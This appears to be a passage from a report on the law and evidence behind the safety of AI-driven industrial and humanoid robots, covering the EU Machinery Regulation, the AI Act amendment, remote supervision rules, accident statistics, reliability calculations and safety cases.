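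Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A software change can count if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. For example, if a factory installs a new AI model that makes a robot carry parts over a walkway, and therefore has to add a scanner and rewire the protective stop, the factory would probably become the manufacturer in law. A new model that needs no such measures would not have this effect, even if it selects the robot's actions in a completely different way.

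### The US standard and OSHA's position

The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group. Its first two parts adopt the two ISO parts, and A3 has planned a third for companies that use robots. The summary in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* mentions a lockable selector for the robot's operating modes, or access codes in its place. A site can use either to keep an unauthorised person from putting a robot into a less protected mode.

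R15.06 is voluntary, and OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, has no regulation specifically for robots. OSHA relies on general rules, including those on machine guarding and locking out power during maintenance. It can also use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If an employer ignores R15.06, OSHA can use the standard as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and knew how to reduce it.

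OSHA's rules apply to employers, so a robot maker doesn't need OSHA's approval before selling a robot. The maker's main legal risk is a lawsuit after an injury, as in the Ford case. A US employer who buys a humanoid for use near workers therefore has to judge the robot's safety without the conformity declaration that EU law would require.

### Stopping and starting under the Machinery Regulation

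The Machinery Regulation has separate requirements for three kinds of stop:

| Stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Normal stop | Brings the machine safely to a complete stop, takes priority over start controls, then cuts power to the actuators |
| Operational stop | May leave the power on, but the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill |
| Emergency stop | Works in every operating mode, backs up other safeguards and does not replace them; releasing it must not restart the machine |

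A humanoid that falls without power is hard to fit into these categories. Standing balanced could qualify as an operational stop, which allows the power to stay on. For an emergency stop, the regulation allows "safeguard movements" where necessary, which could plausibly include sitting down. It also does not require an emergency-stop device if the device would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer might try to use this exception for a humanoid that always falls when stopped, but would still have to protect people from the fall in some other way.

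The stopping requirements in the table don't apply to a mobile robot's "travelling function", which has its own section. That section requires self-propelled machines to slow down, stop and stay still safely under all the loads, speeds and slopes they are designed for. It also requires an emergency device where safety calls for one, but only in a paragraph about a driver, and an autonomous robot may not have a driver. Read literally, the clause on emergency stops covers the fetch robot's arm but not its wheels, though a sensible builder would make one button stop both.

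A person must normally operate a control deliberately to start a machine or to restart it after a stop. But in automatic mode, a machine may start, restart or change its operating conditions on its own, as long as this creates no hazard. An AI planner can therefore begin a new movement by itself if the other safeguards make that safe.

### Machine learning and outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation has extra requirements for machines that have some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving". These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

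The limit on tasks will be hard to apply to general-purpose robots. "Fetch parts from this bench" is a defined task, but "help the worker" could cover almost anything. If the manufacturer defines the task more narrowly, it is easier to check whether the robot has gone beyond it, but the robot loses some of the flexibility an AI planner offers.

Most robot makers can assess their own products. The regulation requires an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work, when a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function. The rules treat a learned person detector differently from an AI planner that only chooses tasks:

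| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI planner with no safety function | The manufacturer |
| Person detector sold separately, not self-evolving | The manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety component sold separately | A notified body |
| Self-evolving safety function built into a robot | A notified body, for that system only |

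The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only systems that continue to learn after installation, while a broader one includes any safety function that a network learned from data. The difference matters for the learned monitors described earlier, because most builders would freeze the network before using it. For a detector sold separately, the reading may make little difference, since a manufacturer without a suitable harmonised standard needs a notified body anyway. But if a robot maker builds a frozen network into its own robot, the narrow reading could let the maker assess the detector without a notified body.

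The Commission's official guide may clarify the term, but only part of it is available. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding, but manufacturers and notified bodies will probably rely on it. A manufacturer planning to sell a robot in January has very little time left to adapt to its recommendations.

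### What a remote supervisor must see and do

The Machinery Regulation introduces a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. The supervisor may be remote and doesn't have to watch continuously. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires the function "where relevant" but doesn't specify when that is.

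The supervisor must receive enough information to have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area. The system must also alert them to current or imminent unforeseen or dangerous situations that need their intervention. For the fetch robot, this could mean a live camera image, a map of its position, and an alarm if it has stopped with a part above someone's hands.

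The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system may allow these actions only if the supervisor can see the machine's area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions even when following a remote order, so a supervisor can't order it to drive into a person its sensors have detected. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

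These limits rule out many of the takeovers described earlier. If the robot wedges a part in a fixture, the supervisor can stop it or send it to a safe position, but steering the gripper to free the part would exceed the limits. A remote operator who did that would probably count as a driver, because the regulation's definition includes someone guiding a machine by remote control. Stricter rules apply to remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if a confirming signal does not arrive within a set time. A builder who wants to offer both supervision and takeover should therefore design them as separate modes with different permissions.

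The condition that the supervisor must be able to see the area seems badly worded for stopping. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor from stopping the robot remotely after a camera failure, when they might most want to. The condition makes sense for starting and moving, because nobody should remotely start a robot without a view of its surroundings. The Commission's guide could settle this. Until then, a builder could make the robot stop automatically when the camera fails, so the supervisor wouldn't need to stop it remotely.

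Section 3.2.4 sets no maximum response time and no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. It also doesn't require the supervisor to read the robot's plans or approve its actions. A company could assign 50 robots to one person if that person had a complete view of each. The regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is consistent with the research on vigilance, but the regulation doesn't specify how many minutes or robots would be too many.

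An autonomous mobile machine must also either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices at its edge, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Some machines need both. In a shared workspace, the robot will have to rely mainly on detection.

### The July 2026 change to the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designer of a high-risk AI system to make sure that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Annex I of the Act lists other product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few provisions of the Act apply, and the remaining requirements have to come from the law for that kind of product.

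The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 14 and the rules on logs and serious incidents.

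| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 27 July 2026 | The change enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The official reason is to avoid overlapping rules and simplify the law for machines that use AI. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. Germany pushed hard for less regulation of industry. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the existing rules a "regulatory straightjacket" for industrial AI.

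The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the omnibus removed critical AI systems from the rules and that later delegated acts could weaken existing safeguards. The German occupational-safety body KAN reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members passed the whole omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote is weak evidence of support for the machinery amendment, because the package covered many other subjects.

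The change would leave people about as well protected if a delegated act arrives on time and keeps the substance of Article 14, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 either. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The main risk is delay, because the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and if none is in force by the deadline, the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply to machinery as a fallback.

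The list of AI Act rules that the delegated act must reflect omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design machines, so a duty for users would not fit there easily. General workplace-safety law requires employers to train their staff, but it is less specific about who should oversee an AI system. A factory could therefore buy a robot with good oversight controls but assign oversight to someone who has no time to use them.

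The delegated act may also not cover most AI planners. Under the AI Act, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if product law requires a third-party assessment. In machinery, this mainly means learned safety functions. A planner that selects which part to fetch would probably not qualify, even though it determines when the arm reaches towards someone's hands.

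### Mobile robots and robots outside industry

The applicable standard depends on where the robot works and how it moves:

| Robot | Main standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robot | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft in mid-2026 |
| Industrial robot that must balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
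| Service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published; revision in its approval phase in mid-2026 |

A wheeled robot with an arm falls under more than one of these standards. ISO 10218-2 covers the arm's work but excludes the hazards of mobility when the arm is on a mobile platform. ISO's draft for industrial mobile robots is meant to cover machines that travel on the ground, except driverless trucks and balancing robots. The builder also has to consider how the base and arm move together. If the base drives towards a person at 1 metre per second while the arm extends forward at 0.25, the gripper approaches the person at 1.25 metres per second, five times the arm's own speed.

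ISO 10218 also assumes a workplace that is closed to the public and used only by working adults. The same robot arm needs a different assessment if it serves customers in a shop, because children may reach for it and the customers are untrained.

ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots in such places. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision, which ISO describes as a final draft awaiting approval, covers service robots more broadly, in both personal and commercial use. It includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots but is not intended for industrial or medical robots. The wider scope could help a company that sells cleaning or delivery robots to shops, but a humanoid that unloads a van in a closed warehouse in the morning and restocks shelves among customers in the afternoon would still be hard to fit under one standard.

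The Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, but it may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is not obvious whether a household humanoid counts as an appliance, so a manufacturer would need to settle this before choosing which requirements to follow.

### Approving actions that an AI system chooses

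None of these rules specifies when a person must approve an action that an AI system has chosen. The safety functions in ISO 10218-1 include enabling switches and restart interlocks, which let a person permit motion in general but don't require them to approve a particular grasp. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the ability to intervene and doesn't require a person to approve each robot action. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot may have to communicate what it is going to do and why, where relevant, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

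The manufacturer's risk assessment could still create a duty to ask for approval. If the assessment finds that the fetch robot may reach past a person only after someone has checked the scene, the approval gate becomes a protective measure. Its failure would raise the risk to people, so it would meet the regulation's definition of a safety function. The manufacturer would then have to show how reliably the gate blocks unapproved actions, which is much harder if the gate runs on the same ordinary computer as the planner.

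An approval gate could not be the only protection, even if it were very reliable. The regulation requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation don't lead to hazardous situations. Accepting a request without reading it is a foreseeable error, especially for someone who has already accepted 50 harmless ones that day. The robot therefore has to stay safe when a person approves the wrong action, through measures such as a protective stop or limits on speed and force. Beyond that, each manufacturer and site can decide which actions need approval.

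## What accidents and tests show about safety

Accident records help employers judge how often fenced industrial arms hurt people, but they cover very few AI-driven robots that work without fences. The argument that those robots are safe has to rest mostly on tests and engineering analysis.

### How many people robots have hurt

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, of which 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot had played a part.

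The number of deaths depends heavily on what counts as a robot. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, covered those years and two more, but must have left out at least 20 of the deaths in the earlier count. Layne thinks the keyword search probably missed some cases.

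*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 among the severe injuries, such as amputations, that employers must report to OSHA. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

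In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) used a much broader source and found 1,076 claims. About 85 percent involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. A fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. Many of these injuries would have happened even if the robot's stop functions had worked perfectly.

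Other countries also count accidents differently. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. A 2018 manual by the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association gives a total of about 30 accidents a year in Japan. The University of Kassel's *Robotik und KI* gives an average of 276 ordinary and 7 severe accidents a year in Germany.

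| Record | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 1.6 |
| United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries reported to OSHA | 10 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims, including minor injuries | 54 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 34 |
| Japan, around 2018 | Robot accidents | 30 |
| Germany, 2005–2012 | Accidents with robots, automatic machines and transfer lines | 283 |

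Ohio seems to have more robot accidents than the whole of Japan, almost certainly because the two count them differently. Robot accidents make up only 0.03 percent of work accidents in Germany, but few people work near a robot, so the risk to those who do could still be high.

Claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, since claims fell even as robots became more common. However, the researchers lacked reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate a claim rate. The state system also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

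### Maintenance, jams and missing guards

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths include the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. People do these jobs because the robot has stopped working properly, often while production is held up.

Most of the victims were trapped. Twenty-five deaths fall under "caught in running equipment or machinery" and only five under being struck by an object or equipment. This supports basing contact limits on the trapped case, despite the lower speeds.

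It is harder to find out how often a guard or stop was missing. Layne found that 10 of the 41 descriptions mentioned a cell, cage or safety curtain, but a mention doesn't show whether the guard was closed, open or bypassed. In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a robot with one, while the other 590 didn't contain enough information to tell. These figures don't show what share of accidents a guard would have prevented.

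In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. He had to put his hand in danger to use the switch.

### Deaths in Japan and the United States

In June 2025, an agency worker was operating welding robots at a Japanese plant that makes transport equipment. The worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment, and the robot trapped them against the jig. They remained in hospital until they died on 7 January 2026. The official notice, Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, describes the accident in one sentence and doesn't mention a fence, an interlock or a stop button.

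In the Ohio data, at least 98 claims, about 9 percent of the total, came from temporary workers placed in manufacturing by agencies. These workers may know the machines less well and have had less training, so a site can't assume that everyone near a robot knows how to stop it.

In Washington State, a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a warehouse worker who was removing debris from it. Claims Journal (2019) reports that the state later issued safety recommendations for such forklifts. If the debris had stopped the forklift, removing it also removed the reason for the stop. A robot stopped this way should stay still until someone outside its reach deliberately restarts it.

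Wanda Holbrook died while doing periodic maintenance, according to EHS Daily Advisor. ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really* describes a lawsuit alleging that several safety mechanisms failed. It was unclear how the robot had entered the area where she was working. Her colleagues found her only afterwards and, as in the 1979 Ford case, nobody was there to press a stop button in time.

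CDC (1985) reported that the operator who died in 1984 after crossing a safety rail was trapped between the back of the robot and a fixed pole, and that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger. A stop button does little to remove this hazard, but moving the pole would have removed it even if workers still crossed the rail.

These cases are better evidence for cutting and locking off power before anyone enters the robot's work area, and for preventing unexpected restarts, than for emergency-stop buttons. The buttons may still be useful, because when someone presses one in time, there is usually no injury and so the incident doesn't appear in these records.

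### Why the record says little about AI-driven robots

Layne's count ends in 2017, before vision-language-action models existed, and most of the deaths in it appear to involve traditional industrial robots. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), last updated in October 2026, still refers to that count.

The Ohio study classes 76 percent of its claims as collaborative, but this doesn't show that arms designed to work without fences caused three quarters of the injuries. Suresh and colleagues used that label for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and their data begins years before such arms were common.

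To compare fenceless robots with older ones, researchers would also need to know how long people spent near each. A robot might run for 4,000 hours a year but have someone within reach for only 400 of them. Dividing its injuries by 4,000 hours instead of 400 would make the risk to people near it look ten times lower than it is. None of the accident counts above includes the time people spent near the robots.

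Near misses could provide evidence sooner, because they are much more common than injuries. But US employers have to report only deaths and certain severe injuries to OSHA. If a humanoid robot stops a few centimetres from someone's face, its operator may be the only one who knows, and has no general duty to tell OSHA.

Even a reported injury may be hard to connect to AI. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that injury data has lacked standard codes for robots and details of how incidents happened. Each Ohio claim contains one to three sentences. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, but for an AI-driven robot, an investigator would also need the software version, the instruction the robot was following and any approval a person had given.

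Removing fences may also change how injuries are split between maintenance and normal work. A fence keeps people away from the robot during production, so they mostly get hurt when they go inside to fix something. Without a fence, they are exposed all day. People will still have to clear jams and clean sensors, so the new risks during normal work will probably add to the existing risks of maintenance.

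### How many hours without an accident are enough

A company may point to a long period without injuries. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher rate would make an accident-free record even less likely. Solving for it gives

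$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company therefore needs about 3 million hours without an injury to show a rate below one injury per million hours. The table converts this into years for robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

| Rate to rule out | Hours without an injury | Fleet of 100 robots | Fleet of 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
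| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 75 years | 7.5 years |

If people are within reach for only a tenth of that time, every period must be ten times as long to support a claim about hours near people. After one injury, the company could still show a rate below one per million hours, but it would need about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

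Even if nobody was hurt in the 65,000 hours that Agility's humanoids logged before Digit 5, their injury rate behind barriers could be as high as 46 per million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same. A fleet of 1,000 robots with a new AI model every month would collect about 333,000 hours per version, enough to rule out only rates above 9 per million hours. Hours from earlier versions are still useful evidence if the update was small, but combining them requires justification. This is difficult for a learned policy because retraining can change its behaviour in situations the update was not meant to affect.

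### What design analysis adds

Engineers can support much lower failure rates by dividing the problem into parts. Imagine a stop circuit with two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a test every 24 hours finds any failure. If the failures are independent, the rate at which both fail between two tests is

$$\lambda^2 T = (10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

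That rate is about one failure in 400 million hours. The manufacturer can test the parts and calculate the circuit's failure rate from its design, so nobody has to run the complete circuit for that long. Most performance-level figures for stop functions are calculated this way.

This result holds only if the channels fail independently. If 1 percent of failures affected both at once, for example because water got into their shared housing, the combined rate would be at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 40 times higher. Design reviews therefore look for shared causes of failure as well as weak parts.

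A similar approach works for the whole robot. The injury rate $r$ can be written as

$$r = d\,p\,q$$

where $d$ is how often a person enters the robot's path, $p$ is the chance that the protection fails when they do, and $q$ is the chance that such a failure causes an injury. With two entries an hour, a failure in one of 10,000 entries and an injury in one of 100 failures, the rate is 2 per million hours.

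Showing that rate directly would take 1.5 million hours without an injury. Showing that protection fails less than once in 10,000 entries takes 30,000 staged entries without a failure, which would take 500 hours at one a minute. A machine can push a dummy into the robot's path, so no one has to be at risk.

This saves a lot of time, but the staged entries have to resemble real ones, and the numbers have to come from the same situation. A worker who bends down, for example, may be harder for the sensors to detect and more likely to take the blow on the head, which raises both $p$ and $q$.

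For a learned detector, component data is little help in estimating $p$, because the detector's most important failures may occur while all the hardware is working. Two networks trained on the same images are also poor substitutes for two independent channels, since both may miss a person in the same unusual posture. The University of Kassel notes that established product-safety methods can't measure how well AI-based safety systems reduce risk.

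### Safety cases with a learned model inside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with an overall claim, such as "this robot can fetch parts at this bench without seriously injuring anyone", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. For the bench robot, part of it might look like this:

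| Claim | Evidence | Weak point with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| We have identified the important hazards | Hazard analysis, accident reports, observation of the work | The model may combine skills in a way nobody considered |
| The robot detects everyone who comes close | Scanner certification, staged entries | A learned detector may miss people unlike those in its tests |
| It stops before reaching them | Measured stopping distances | The model may choose a heavier load or a posture nobody measured |
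| Any remaining contact stays within the limits | Force measurements at likely contact points | The arm may touch people somewhere else |
| The evidence still applies | Version records, repeated tests | An update may change behaviour throughout the task |

A safety case lets a reviewer see which evidence supports which claim. A company might have excellent evidence about braking and almost none about detection, and a single overall score would hide that. But the people who write a safety case want the robot approved and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. A reviewer who doesn't answer to the project should try to find a hazard missing from the first row, because testing in the other rows can't make up for that omission.

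A safety case is much easier to make if it depends as little as possible on the learned model. If the safety controller limits speed, force and workspace whatever the model commands, the builder only has to show that those limits are safe and that the model can't bypass them. The builder can then replace the model without remeasuring every stopping distance, provided the new model stays within the tested loads and postures.

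Fixed limits aren't enough when safety depends on understanding the scene. They can keep an arm slow, but they can't ensure that the object in its gripper is blunt or that a container is empty. The safety case then has to include evidence about the robot's AI model, or the site has to remove the hazard, for instance by keeping knives and hot liquids away from the robot.

### Task success at Mercedes-Benz

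Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That rate is impressive for a general-purpose robot model, but it measures how often the robot completed its task, not how safe it was for people nearby.

Any success rate can count a pick as a success even if the robot narrowly misses someone's head, and as a failure if the robot abandons it because a person has stepped forward.

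Nobody can convert the 96 percent success rate into an injury rate either, because it doesn't show how often failures hurt people. A robot that attempted one part a minute with 96 percent success would fail 2.4 times an hour. That would mean 240 injuries per million hours if one failure in 10,000 hurt someone, but only 0.24 if one in 10 million did. Neither figure includes injuries during successful attempts.

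An employer considering such a robot should ask for separate figures on how many hours people spent within its reach, how close they came while it was moving, how often the protective stop acted, and how often it failed to act when it should have. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, similarly argues that polished demonstrations show what a robot does in ideal conditions, not in the rare situations that determine whether it is safe.

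### Which evidence bears most directly on harm

The methods in earlier sections rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table ranks the methods by how directly their evidence concerns injuries to people, not by how useful they might be.

| Rank | Method | Most direct evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops and cutting power | Investigated deaths, measured stopping distances, component failure rates | No count of the injuries that stops prevent |
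| 2 | Separation monitoring | Measured delays and position errors, short trials near real workers | No long-term count of missed people |
| 3 | AI-based checks | Dangerous commands and images, a few runs on real robots | Too few physical tests, and harm usually judged from labels or simulations |
| 4 | Approval gates | Simulated requests and attacks | No measure of how often people accept dangerous robot actions |

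Stops come first because investigators have found people dead beside machines that still had power. The evidence is strongest for cutting power before someone enters a fenced cell. It is weaker for emergency-stop buttons in open workspaces, and much weaker for stopping a humanoid robot, which researchers have studied mostly in simulation.

Separation monitoring can prevent injuries because a robot that has stopped before a person arrives can't drive into them. Sanders and colleagues call for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, because so many of the severe injuries were to fingers. The injury data suggests testing whether monitors detect hands and fingers, since a monitor that reliably detects a whole person walking up to a bench could still miss a hand.

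Direct evidence of what robot contact does to the body includes the pain measurements behind the contact limits and tests by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, who used a lightweight robot arm holding tools such as a screwdriver and a knife. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that, without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue (some tests used lamb). A low-powered arm can therefore still cause a serious wound if it holds a tool like these.

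The safety evidence for AI-based checks is slightly stronger than the evidence for approval gates. Tests of these checks measure whether the system recognises something that could hurt a person, and a few used physical robots. However, the results often come from a fixed set of dangerous scenes and provide little information about how common such scenes are at work.

Approval gates come last because their tests left out the human judgement that is supposed to prevent harm. Studies of supervisors give reasons to doubt that judgement, but they don't measure it in people working beside a robot. In a more direct test, trained workers would judge a mix of safe and dangerous proposals at a real bench, with dummies in place of people, and researchers would count how often an approved proposal led to the arm hitting a dummy.
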